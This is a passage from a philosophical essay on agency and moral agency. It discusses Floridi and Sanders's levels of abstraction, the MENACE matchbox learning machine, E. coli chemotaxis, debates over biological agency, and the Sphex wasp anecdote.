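Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think that every question about agency requires a decision of this kind. Their *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) defines a *level of abstraction* as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For example, a wine taster records colour, acidity and sweetness, while a buyer records the maker, vintage and price, and neither is mistaken about the wine.

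The details that a level of abstraction leaves out can change how a system appears to behave. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a chess game while seeing only which column each piece is in, where the columns run from one player to the other. A rook that moves along its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. Nobody could work out the rules of the game from this view alone.

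Their three criteria for agency apply only at a stated level. A system is *interactive* if it can respond to a stimulus by changing its state, *autonomous* if it can change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi, in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), gives an example for each combination, all at the level of what a video camera would record in 30 seconds:

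| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | No | Yes | None found |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox, mill |
| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut (a huge processional cart) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice, a human being |

Only Alice is an agent. The rock fails all three criteria when seen through the camera, but Floridi and Sanders point out that a rock erodes over the years, absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night, so at a more detailed level it is interactive.

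Some of the other rows are odd. An ordinary thermostat responds to the room but never changes its rule for responding, so it should not count as adaptable. Floridi himself says a few pages later that a hospital thermostat that monitors the temperature and the patients' well-being is neither autonomous nor adaptable. It would become an agent only if it were autonomous and could regulate its own criteria for operating.

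The pendulum is a more serious problem. According to Floridi and Sanders, a swinging pendulum is autonomous at a level that ignores gravity and air resistance. It becomes adaptable if we include air resistance, and interactive if we also include the whistling sound it makes. Unless these additions cancel its autonomy, a whistling pendulum meets all three criteria and is an agent. Few people would accept this conclusion, and we seem able to avoid it only by choosing to observe pendulums in less detail.

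Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus also meet the three criteria. This is part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to organisms. If a tentacle meets the criteria, then meeting them is not enough for acting in the sense we normally mean when we say that the octopus did something.

### MENACE

Floridi's most instructive example is the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or MENACE, a machine simple enough to build at home. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, described it in 1961. It uses matchboxes and coloured beads to learn to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe).

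Michie used one matchbox for each of the 304 positions MENACE can face on its turn, treating mirror images and rotations as the same position. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. An operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator leaves out the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one extra of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra.

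If a box holds two beads for move A and two for move B, the chance of A is 1/2. If MENACE plays A and loses, the box is left with one A bead and two B beads, so the chance of A next time is 1/3. After a draw it would be 3/5, and after a win 5/7. A second consecutive loss with A would leave no A beads, and MENACE would never play A from that position again.

Floridi considers MENACE at three levels. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to its opponent's moves and choose its own in ways the board does not determine. It appears interactive and autonomous, but one game is too short to show learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament can see from the results that its way of choosing moves is changing. At this level MENACE is also adaptable, so it is an agent.

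But suppose the observer opens the boxes and reads the operator's instructions. If a box holds *a* beads for A and *b* for B, the chance of A is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After a game in which MENACE played A, the operator removes one A bead for a loss, adds one for a draw and adds three for a win. These instructions are the same in every game, and only the numbers of beads change. The observer now sees a change of state under a fixed rule, where before the rule itself seemed to change. Floridi concludes that at this level MENACE is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

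This is an exact version of the complaint that a thing cannot be acting if someone could read its program. But the same method works on anything that learns. If we count whatever changes during learning as part of the system's state, the remaining rule is fixed. A neuroscientist who could record every connection in the brain of the adult on the ledge, along with the laws by which those connections change, could describe the adult's whole upbringing as a series of updates to that state. If reading the instructions shows that MENACE isn't an agent, this description would show that the adult isn't one either.

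Floridi answers that people choose a level of abstraction for a reason, which itself needs justifying. He thinks a level that hides the code is appropriate for modern software because users usually can't see it. But publishing the code doesn't change anything the software has already done. It would be especially strange if accountability followed agency here, since a company could then make its product accountable for harm by keeping the code secret.

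The test that Kenton and colleagues propose handles MENACE better. If the players changed the game so that three in a row loses, moves that used to win would lose, the operator would remove the beads for those moves, and other moves would become more likely. MENACE would adapt its policy (its chances of making each move from each position) because its moves had different effects. Someone who had read the instructions could work this out in advance, but knowing how MENACE adapts is no reason to deny that it does.

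Dennett makes a related point about people. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including how his fingers move as he dials a number to order shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order. That pattern is real whether or not anyone needs it to make a prediction. MENACE shows a weaker form of this pattern, since many different arrangements of beads would play equally well.

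A better reason to hesitate over whether MENACE acts is that its matchboxes can't pick out a bead, make a move or recognise a win. The operator does all of this, so we might say that the operator is playing noughts and crosses by an unusual method. A computer version wouldn't need an operator, so this objection doesn't apply to learning machines in general. Someone would still have decided that three in a row counts as success, but that is the separate complaint about who set the goals.

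### Mindless morality

For an agent to be a moral agent, Floridi and Sanders require only that it can cause good or evil. In their example, a camera shows two entities, H and W, looking after hospital patients. Both record data about a patient's health, adjust the room's temperature without waiting for a prompt, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is software, but the camera doesn't show which. Floridi argues that anyone who can't tell them apart should accept that both are moral agents, because both meet this condition.

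Floridi considers several objections. Software may seem to have no goals, but engineers can give it some, and H and W would still look alike. It may have no mental states, but an observer can't inspect those directly in people either. As for freedom, a machine like W could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and could have chosen differently given other information. Floridi thinks this is all the freedom we need to ask of people.

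Floridi takes the objection from responsibility more seriously. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame an app, but he separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for good or evil if it is the source of it, but morally responsible only if it also has the right kind of intentions. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he didn't know who the man was. When software does harm, we can repair, disconnect or delete it without punishing it, just as we can raise a river's banks without punishing the river. Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality".

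According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, morality can also be treated as a threshold defined on the observables at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For an email filter, the observable might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If people decide to tolerate 2 per cent, a filter that missorts 15 messages in 1,000 is good, and one that missorts 30 is evil. In the hospital, the threshold could be a permitted gap between how well the patients are and how well they ought to be.

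Floridi applies this threshold to MENACE, although he admits that the example is somewhat contrived. He suggests that if a company sold MENACE as a computer game, the program would behave unethically by still losing after a reasonable period of learning, since customers would get bored and the game might fail. But losing at noughts and crosses isn't a moral failing. The threshold measures how well a product meets its specification, as sharpness does for a knife. Failing to meet a specification matters morally in a hospital and hardly at all in a game, and the difference comes from the patients' interests, not from anything in the machine.

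One might reply that a learning filter is less like a knife than this suggests, because its user's standard shapes its behaviour. If the user corrected it the other way, it would learn to sort messages the other way. But the standard shapes the filter only through these corrections, and the filter doesn't need to grasp why anyone would want to see one message and not another. On the argument from guidance, that is not enough for its behaviour to be right or wrong.

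The hospital example also relies heavily on the camera, which couldn't distinguish a nurse who misread a label from one who poisoned a patient to inherit his money. Nobody would conclude that the two nurses had done the same thing. If the footage leaves out what we need to judge two human beings, the fact that a machine looks human in it doesn't show very much. Floridi could say that the nurses differ only in responsibility. But many people would say that the poisoner's act was also more wrong, and accountability in his sense can't capture that, because each nurse is the source of a death. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* separates morality from responsibility, but it seems to count much of what we ordinarily mean by morality as responsibility.

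Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the method of levels and use it against this conclusion. They contrast the user's view of a system with that of its designer, who can see the table that controls the system and whether the system can modify it. If the system cannot modify the table, they argue, the designer can see a difference between the system and a human being, the system is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Even if the system can modify the table completely and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, its designer keeps a strong moral responsibility.

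The designer's view does matter for assigning responsibility. Whoever builds a machine to rewrite its own table has chosen to release something whose behaviour may be hard to foresee. But the designer's responsibility doesn't show that the machine isn't a moral agent. Parents can be responsible for how they raised a son who commits a crime at thirty, and the son is responsible for the crime as well. To rule out the machine as a moral agent, we would need a further argument about what it can and cannot do.

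Other critics think the original notion of an agent was too thin. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises the three criteria and the use of thresholds. Floridi has since described language models such as ChatGPT as "intelligence-free" agents, and van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, questions whether they are agents. She proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". This is closer to how philosophers of action use the word, and it would exclude the whistling pendulum.

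### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Abel and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that no choice of definition will remove the observer. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on work about living systems, and argue that we can't apply any of them without first making a commitment of our own. Together these commitments form a *reference frame*, which fixes four things:

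- The boundary between the system and its surroundings. When a person pokes at something with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world.
- The variables we use to decide whether the system is the source of its action. Kenton and colleagues say themselves that their test is relative to a choice of variables.
- The principle by which we decide that a system is really pursuing a goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
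- The changes in behaviour that count as adaptation. A thermostat adapts every time it switches the heater, if any change of output counts, and never adapts if only a change of policy does.

The last of these may explain why Floridi's table lists a thermostat as adaptable even though his definition seems to exclude it. It also explains how MENACE can learn at one level and merely follow rules at another.

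Abel and colleagues also call these commitments "arbitrary", which is a much stronger claim. Speed depends on a reference frame too. A cup on a train table is at rest relative to the table and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, but observers in both frames agree about whether it falls off and breaks. A judgement can depend on a frame even if some frames are unsuitable and some facts are the same in all of them.

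Their best evidence is a result about inferring goals from behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis that every outcome is worth zero to the system, since a system that is indifferent to everything has no reason to do one thing rather than another. But the hypothesis fits any behaviour because it makes no predictions, which is a good reason to reject it as an account of the system's goals.

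We can also intervene, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour leaves goals undetermined when no one intervenes. They point out that we could credit even a broken thermostat, stuck on 20°C, with the goal of setting the room to 20°C. But if we turn the dial to 17°C, a working thermostat changes its behaviour and the stuck one does not. A similar test counts against the rock's supposed goal. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasted iron filings, which press against a card held between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who would find a way round any wall between him and Juliet. A rock that rolls into a wall stays there, like the filings against the card. Observers with different frames could agree about the results of these experiments.

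Frames still differ over cases like the ordinary thermostat, which corrects errors but never checks whether its corrections work. Someone designing a heating system may reasonably call it a minimal agent because it controls a variable, while someone looking for systems that respond to the effects of their own actions may just as reasonably refuse. Once both have described what the thermostat does, they may disagree only about whether to use the word "agent".

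The moral question leaves less room to choose a frame. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into four levels and notes that discussions of morality and free will typically assume the highest. There seems to be a good reason for this. If right and wrong require that a standard could guide a system, we have to use a frame that shows whether anything could count as a reason for that system. In such a frame we may look at everything in MENACE, including the beads and the instructions. Suppose its opponent is a six-year-old who cries whenever she loses. Her tears can't affect MENACE's next move, because the boxes distinguish only positions on the board, though the operator could notice her crying and decide to let her win.

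The boundary is harder to settle, at least for machines. We can draw it around the thermostat, the thermostat and the heater, or the whole house with the people who set the dial, and nothing the thermostat does singles out one of these. A living cell builds and repairs a membrane between itself and its surroundings, so its boundary may not depend on where we choose to draw it.

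## Whether a bacterium has goals of its own

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugars and amino acids and away from some poisons. A person chooses the temperature a thermostat maintains, but no one designed the bacterium to behave this way. If any simple system has goals of its own, a living cell is a good candidate.

### How E. coli finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, which are long, thin filaments. A cell typically has between one and eight. They turn about 100 times a second, according to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*. When all of them turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a *run*. When one turns clockwise, it leaves the bundle and the cell *tumbles*, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, as Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015)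 report in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*.

The cell can't steer, but it runs for longer when it is heading towards food. Suppose runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second. Tumbles point the cell in either direction equally often, so on average each pair of runs brings it closer by the distance it swims in half a second. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals *chemotaxis*.

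To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. Most bacteria are too small to compare the concentrations at their two ends, as *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains, so they compare the present with the recent past. (There are exceptions. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* describes bacteria that sense differences in space as they crawl over a surface.) In *E. coli* the signal travels as follows:

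1. Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors in the cell's membrane. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor, which *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* lists.
2. The receptors control an enzyme inside the cell, CheA, which attaches phosphate to itself. When an attractant binds, CheA does this less.
3. CheA passes its phosphate to a small protein, CheY. According to *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space*, CheY carrying phosphate drifts to the flagellar motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Less active CheA therefore means fewer tumbles and longer runs.
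4. Another enzyme, CheZ, strips the phosphate from CheY, so old signals fade.

By themselves, these steps would produce long runs wherever attractant was plentiful, even if the cell was swimming out of it. A chemical memory prevents this. One enzyme adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another removes them. Extra methyl groups make a receptor more active, which cancels the effect of the attractant, but the change takes seconds or longer. The attractant bound to the receptors therefore reflects the current concentration, while the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration has risen, the cell tumbles less. If it stays constant, the methyl groups catch up and the cell returns to its usual tumbling rate.

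Krembel and colleagues showed how much depends on this memory. They engineered cells with only one kind of receptor and put them on soft agar, a jelly that bacteria can swim through, near a source of attractant. Cells whose receptors had all four sites for methyl groups spread about twice as far towards the source as away from it, while cells with none of these sites spread equally far in both directions.

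The memory also lets the cell respond to proportional changes in concentration over a wide range, so a rise from 100 units to 110 has roughly the same effect as a rise from 10 to 11. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* puts the smallest detectable change in receptor occupancy at about one part in a thousand.

Biologists can thus read much of this bacterium's program but, as with MENACE, that is no reason to deny that the bacterium acts. It is harder to say whether its behaviour is rigid and whether its goals are its own.

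### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), argue that a bacterium can be a genuine agent. Starting from ordinary usage, they describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They turn this description into three conditions for agency.

The system must define its own boundary. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the argument goes, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its processes keep one another going. The membrane holds the enzymes together, and the enzymes make the materials for the membrane. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, supports at least one other, and would run down if left alone. Sugar in the water affects the cell but does not depend on it, so it belongs to the environment.

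This answers the problem of boundaries better than anything available for a thermostat, though it may not pick out just one boundary. Gut bacteria make vitamins that their host uses, and the host feeds the bacteria, so together they may also form a network of this kind. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that such networks can overlap and nest. On their view, we discover the boundaries rather than choose them, even if there are several.

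The system must also be the source of its activity, a condition called *interactional asymmetry*. An agent doesn't have to supply the energy for its movement. A gliding bird, for example, gets most of its energy from the wind. We also can't identify the source just by measuring whether the system or its environment has more influence on the other. A woman who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as one who falls, under the same gravity, except for a split second at the start.

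Barandiaran and colleagues express what is special about that split second with three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact. In the first two equations, the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both of them. These equations are symmetrical and apply to a falling rock as well as to a diver. The third equation breaks the symmetry because the system's own state changes some of the conditions, *p*, during some interval *T*. The diver uses her leg muscles to go from standing on solid ground to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down. The bacterium reverses a flagellum, which changes the direction in which it meets the food.

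They admit that whoever builds the model often chooses what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable. So the second condition may depend on an observer, even though they removed the observer from the first.

Finally, the system must regulate its activity by a norm of its own. Someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't directed at anything, so it isn't something she does. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

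| Case | Defines its own boundary? | Source of the activity? | Activity answers to its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming by chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

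A gas in a container is not an agent, because the container gives it its shape and it has no boundary of its own. A cell is not an agent in passive osmosis, because water or dissolved substances cross its membrane without the cell controlling the flow. A kitten that needs to stay warm is not an agent when its mother does the warming. These judgments apply to particular interactions, so the same kitten is an agent when it crawls towards her.

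### A norm that a cell can fail

A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, because a law of nature describes what planets do. If a planet's motion doesn't match the law, the error is in the law or in the calculation. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, they did not treat the mismatch as a mistake by Mercury.

A bacterium's existence is precarious. Its parts keep breaking down, and it dies unless it takes in energy and materials to rebuild them. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, contrasted this with a lump of matter, such as a stone, that persists by inertia. Some conditions are therefore good for the bacterium's continuation and others bad, whatever an observer thinks. If it swims away from the only sugar in reach, it has done badly by a standard that comes from its own organisation.

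A thermostat has no such standard. If the room stays at 12°C, the thermostat has failed to do what the people in the room use it for, but it doesn't start to fall apart. For the same reason, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which merely optimises a function fixed from outside should not count as a model of agency. But they don't restrict agency to living things. A machine could qualify if its actions helped maintain its own organisation.

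A candle flame is a problem for this argument. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the vapour burns, producing more heat. These processes sustain one another, and the flame goes out without wax or oxygen. But hardly anyone would say that a flame ought to find more wax, or that it has failed when it goes out.

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a flame isn't an agent because it doesn't regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the flame lacks a norm. On their account the norm comes from self-maintenance, and in their table they attribute one even to a cell that is passively absorbing something. So either the flame has a norm too, or self-maintenance isn't enough to produce one.

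It may be best to understand the norm more modestly. "If the cell is to survive, it needs sugar" and "if the flame is to keep burning, it needs wax" are both true, but neither implies that it matters whether the cell or the flame lasts. The cell differs from the flame because much of its activity tends to secure what it needs, so we can ask whether a particular piece of that activity succeeded. This is a real standard of success, but it is much weaker than the full sense of "ought".

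### Swimming towards something that is not food

The bacterium in the table swims by chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism, the chemical processes by which it uses food. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published evidence that *E. coli* does not swim this way. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list what he found:

- Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolise extensively do not attract them.
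- Some chemicals that they can't metabolise do attract them.
- Chemicals still attract them when another chemical that they can metabolise is present.
- Chemicals with similar structures compete with one another as attractants, but not with chemicals of a different structure.
- Some mutants no longer swim towards certain attractants, although they can still metabolise them.

All five findings suggest that the bacteria respond to whatever fits their receptors, whether or not it feeds them. The competition between similar chemicals is especially strong evidence because, if so, only chemicals that bind to the same receptor should mask each other. If the cells were responding to energy, any good food should be able to mask any other.

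In the soft agar experiment by Krembel and colleagues, the bacteria spread twice as far towards an attractant that could not feed them. It was a relative of aspartate that the cells do not metabolise.

By the standard of survival, a cell that swims to a useless chemical makes an error, much as a hungry person would by filling up on artificial sweetener. This result supports the claim that the cell has a norm of survival, because it gives a clear example of failure, and a norm, unlike the law of gravity, must be possible to violate.

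However, the definition that Barandiaran and colleagues give does not allow for this error. They require an agent to change its interaction with the environment in an "adaptive" way, which they define as helping to maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. Swimming to the useless chemical does not help to maintain any of them. Taken literally, the definition implies that the bacterium is not an agent when it does this, and more generally that no agent ever acts unsuccessfully.

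The obvious fix is to require only that such changes usually help. In nature, a molecule that fits the aspartate receptor probably is aspartate, so swimming towards it usually helps the cell. But we must then explain why the usual case sets the standard for this one. The most natural answer is that the receptor evolved because it led the cell's ancestors to food. That answer bases the norm on past natural selection rather than on how the cell maintains itself now.

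Norms based on self-maintenance can conflict with norms based on natural selection. Some *E. coli* cells burst to release a toxin that kills competing strains, which benefits relatives that are immune to it. Bursting destroys the cell, so it fails by the standard of self-maintenance, yet natural selection has favoured it.

There is a further problem with chemotaxis of the kind Adler described. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent drives itself as a whole and that a local mechanism inside it does not drive it. If the receptors, CheA and CheY control the swimming whatever is going on in the rest of the cell, they look like just such a local mechanism. The paper leaves open how to classify behaviour that is adaptive but independent of the rest of the organism, and gives a reflex as an example. (Whether a whole can cause anything that its parts don't is a question for the section on swarms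 and companies.)

Adler found that glycerol did not attract *E. coli*, although the cells metabolise it, but Egbert and colleagues report that another group later observed attraction at similar concentrations. There is also evidence that the attraction of *E. coli* to proline, succinate and oxygen depends on metabolism, so this species seems to have both metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent chemotaxis. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used a computer model to show why having both could be useful. In its basic form, each kind failed to keep the simulated cell alive in some situations, and a simple switch between them was enough to combine the two.

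The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* fits the table much better. Chemicals that are similar to its attractants but useless to it do not attract it. If experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, so that the chemical no longer feeds it, the bacterium stops swimming towards that chemical but still swims towards others. It therefore passes a test similar to the one the thermostat failed when an electrician wired the heater backwards.

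A bacterium can do this without detecting food. In the 2010 model, a simulated cell has no receptors, and its chance of tumbling rises with the amount of a substance that its metabolism produces. It therefore tends to stay in place when it is well fed and swim away when it is hungry. The rule is simple and fixed, but what the cell approaches depends on whether approaching it helps the cell.

Even given Adler's findings, there is therefore still a standard by which the cell's swimming can succeed or fail. But the findings count against the further claim that this standard regulates the swimming, at least for many of the chemicals that attract *E. coli*. That claim is much more plausible for *A. brasilense*.

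### Agency or just chemistry?

Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind, thinks that agency appeared long before perception or thought. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), he defines *primitive agency* as behaviour that comes from the whole organism and serves its biological functions. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating the hairs on its surface, can be a primitive agent without representing anything. Burge also holds that natural norms, which are standards of how well such behaviour fulfils its function, apply whether or not any creature recognises them.

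This account easily accommodates a bacterium that swims to a useless chemical, because behaviour can serve a function in general and fail to fulfil it on a given occasion. Its weak point is the requirement that the behaviour come from the whole organism. Burge takes this to mean that the behaviour comes from the organism's central behavioural capacities. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers whether the centre might be the cell's nucleus or the nervous system, but a bacterium has neither. Pollon concludes that no observation could refute Burge's account and that it is therefore trivial.

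Pollon's own proposal is more demanding. He argues that simple organisms move towards the place that is best for them overall, given several environmental features that often compete, such as food in one direction and danger in another. An observer can test this by changing one feature and seeing whether the organism settles somewhere else.

In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) proposes that agency is the capacity to respond to *affordances*, the opportunities and dangers that an environment presents to a particular organism. This capacity comes in degrees, with bacteria near the bottom of the scale and people near the top. If agency instead required cognition, we would have to say either that bacteria are mere automata or that they think. Fulda finds both implausible, because bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that cognitive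 agents have.

The useless attractant is a difficulty for this view because it offers the bacterium no nourishment, and so no opportunity to respond to. Saying that the cell mistakes it for food sounds like attributing cognition to the cell. In *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, Djedovic (2020), who defends a similar account of agency, holds that only cognitive systems can take the world to be a certain way regardless of how it is. Perhaps the bacterium responds to a cue that usually accompanies food. In that case, its relation to its environment is more like that of the automatic door that opens for a thief, and less direct than talk of affordances suggests.

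Other philosophers and biologists think that all of this is chemistry described in the language of purpose. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise the claim that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. They call it theoretically unsound and say that current biology does not support it. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that it isn't clear how to apply the word to things that have none. He regards talk of an organism's decisions as a convenient way to describe how a mechanism operates. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, says in the same essay that "agency" often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for the ability to respond flexibly.

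Defenders of biological agency reply that they never meant anything mysterious by it. The biologist Sonia Sultan says the agency she has in mind results from physical processes and involves neither conscious desire nor intention. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that the claims DiFrisco and Gawne attack would need strong proof, but complains that they have chosen a broad target.

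The sceptics are right that "it swam there because of its agency" explains nothing. We understand why *E. coli* tumbles less in rising aspartate because we know about CheA, CheY and the methyl groups. But a purpose can usefully describe what a mechanism achieves without being an extra force inside it. Bourrat and Barron (2026) point out in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that goal-based explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

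Descriptions such as "It is looking for food" can also be false. If a bacterium is looking for food, it should ignore a chemical that can't feed it. *E. coli* doesn't ignore the aspartate relative, but *A. brasilense* does ignore chemicals it can't feed on. So DiFrisco seems to go too far when he tells Quanta Magazine that we can't test whether organisms devise their own goals unless they can report on their mental states. He might answer that *A. brasilense* did not devise the goal of feeding itself, since natural selection gave it a metabolism that works this way. That is true, but nobody devised their own need for food. The experiments can still show whether being fed affects what the organism does next.

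Kant held that every part of a living thing is both a means and an end, and that biologists have to judge the organism as if it existed for its own sake. According to Moss (2024), in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, Kant thought this judgement was unavoidable but subjective, a result of the limits of human understanding. Kant would probably not have accepted the experiments on *A. brasilense* as proof of a purpose in nature, but they do give us better grounds for attributing purpose to some behaviour than to other behaviour.

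### Survival and morality

Some strains of *E. coli* make a toxin that can destroy a patient's kidneys and kill her. Even if the bacteria in her gut are agents, with survival as their norm, it doesn't follow that they did anything wrong.

Killing the patient isn't wrong by the bacteria's own norm. If they die with her, they have failed to survive. If they have already spread to someone else, the infection has succeeded by the standard of natural selection. In both cases, her life counts only as a means to theirs. Meeting a standard of success doesn't make an act morally good, since a burglar who opens a safe silently meets the standards of burglary.

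Barandiaran and colleagues say that an organism does not acquire a norm when observers judge it by their own standards, including ethical ones. But the fact that morality is our standard and not the bacteria's can't fully explain why they do no wrong, because a murderer who cares nothing for morality still does wrong.

The argument from guidance explains the difference. The murderer could have treated his victim's life as a reason to stop, but nothing in a bacterium could represent the patient's life as a reason for or against anything. Suppose a strain had a receptor for a chemical that patients release when in pain, and stopped making its toxin whenever that chemical was present. This strain would be less dangerous but no kinder, because it would stop just as readily if a technician dripped the chemical into a dish, and it would go on poisoning a patient in agony whose body did not make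 it.

Human compassion depends on chemistry too, and a recorded scream can fool us. But a nurse who learns that the scream was recorded stops looking for the patient, and if she reads that a silent patient is in agony, she goes to help. She can respond to a patient's pain however she learns of it. This is at least part of the open-ended responsiveness that Fulda finds missing in bacteria.

A bacterium may well act, yet it does no wrong. This is consistent with the agency condition, which doesn't imply that every agent is open to moral evaluation. But it shows that the condition can't explain every case of innocence. A falling rock does no wrong because it doesn't act, and that explanation may not apply to the bacterium.

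Floridi and Sanders might disagree. A bacterium responds to chemicals, tumbles unprompted, and adjusts its sensitivity as it swims, so at a suitable level of abstraction it seems to meet their three criteria for agency. Since it can also do harm, they would apparently have to call it a moral agent. They could say that it is accountable for the patient's death but not responsible, and that we may kill it without blaming it. But doctors already say that the infection caused her death, and already give antibiotics, so calling the bacterium a moral agent seems to add nothing.

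If self-maintenance gives a cell goals, Paul Taylor has a stronger case for saying that every organism has a good of its own. A course of antibiotics would then thwart the goals of an enormous number of bacteria. Yet few people think that a sick person needs even a weak excuse for taking antibiotics. This suggests that they do not regard having a goal as enough to make something a moral patient, something that can be wronged, if it has no feeling about whether the goal is achieved.

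## Reflex and choice in a wasp and a rat

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she repeats this for as long as anyone keeps moving the cricket, and one observer moved it forty times.

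The story has become a standard illustration of the claim that seemingly intelligent behaviour is really a rigid reaction to cues. Dean Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer, told it in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) and compared the wasp's routine to subroutines in a computer's memory. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the word to describe a common fear about free will, that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

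### What the wasps did

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Wooldridge probably found it in *The Science of Life* (1931), a popular book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book describes an American wasp that soon stopped repeating herself, but Wooldridge left her out. Keijzer also collected the results of later tests:

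| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp repeated the inspection 40 times, and the others he tried were just as stubborn |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, another colony | Wasps dragged the cricket straight in, the first after two or three rounds |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Broke the loop on all three days reported, after about four rounds on two days and seven on the third |
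| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 rounds before breaking the loop |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four rounds |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the inspection all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

So some wasps keep repeating the inspection for a long time, but many don't. Repeating it may also be sensible, just as it's sensible for a driver to check her mirrors every time she pulls out, even if someone makes her stop and start again forty times. Teschner found that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so they can't skip the visit. Brockmann thought the repetition helps because prey easily gets stuck in the nest.

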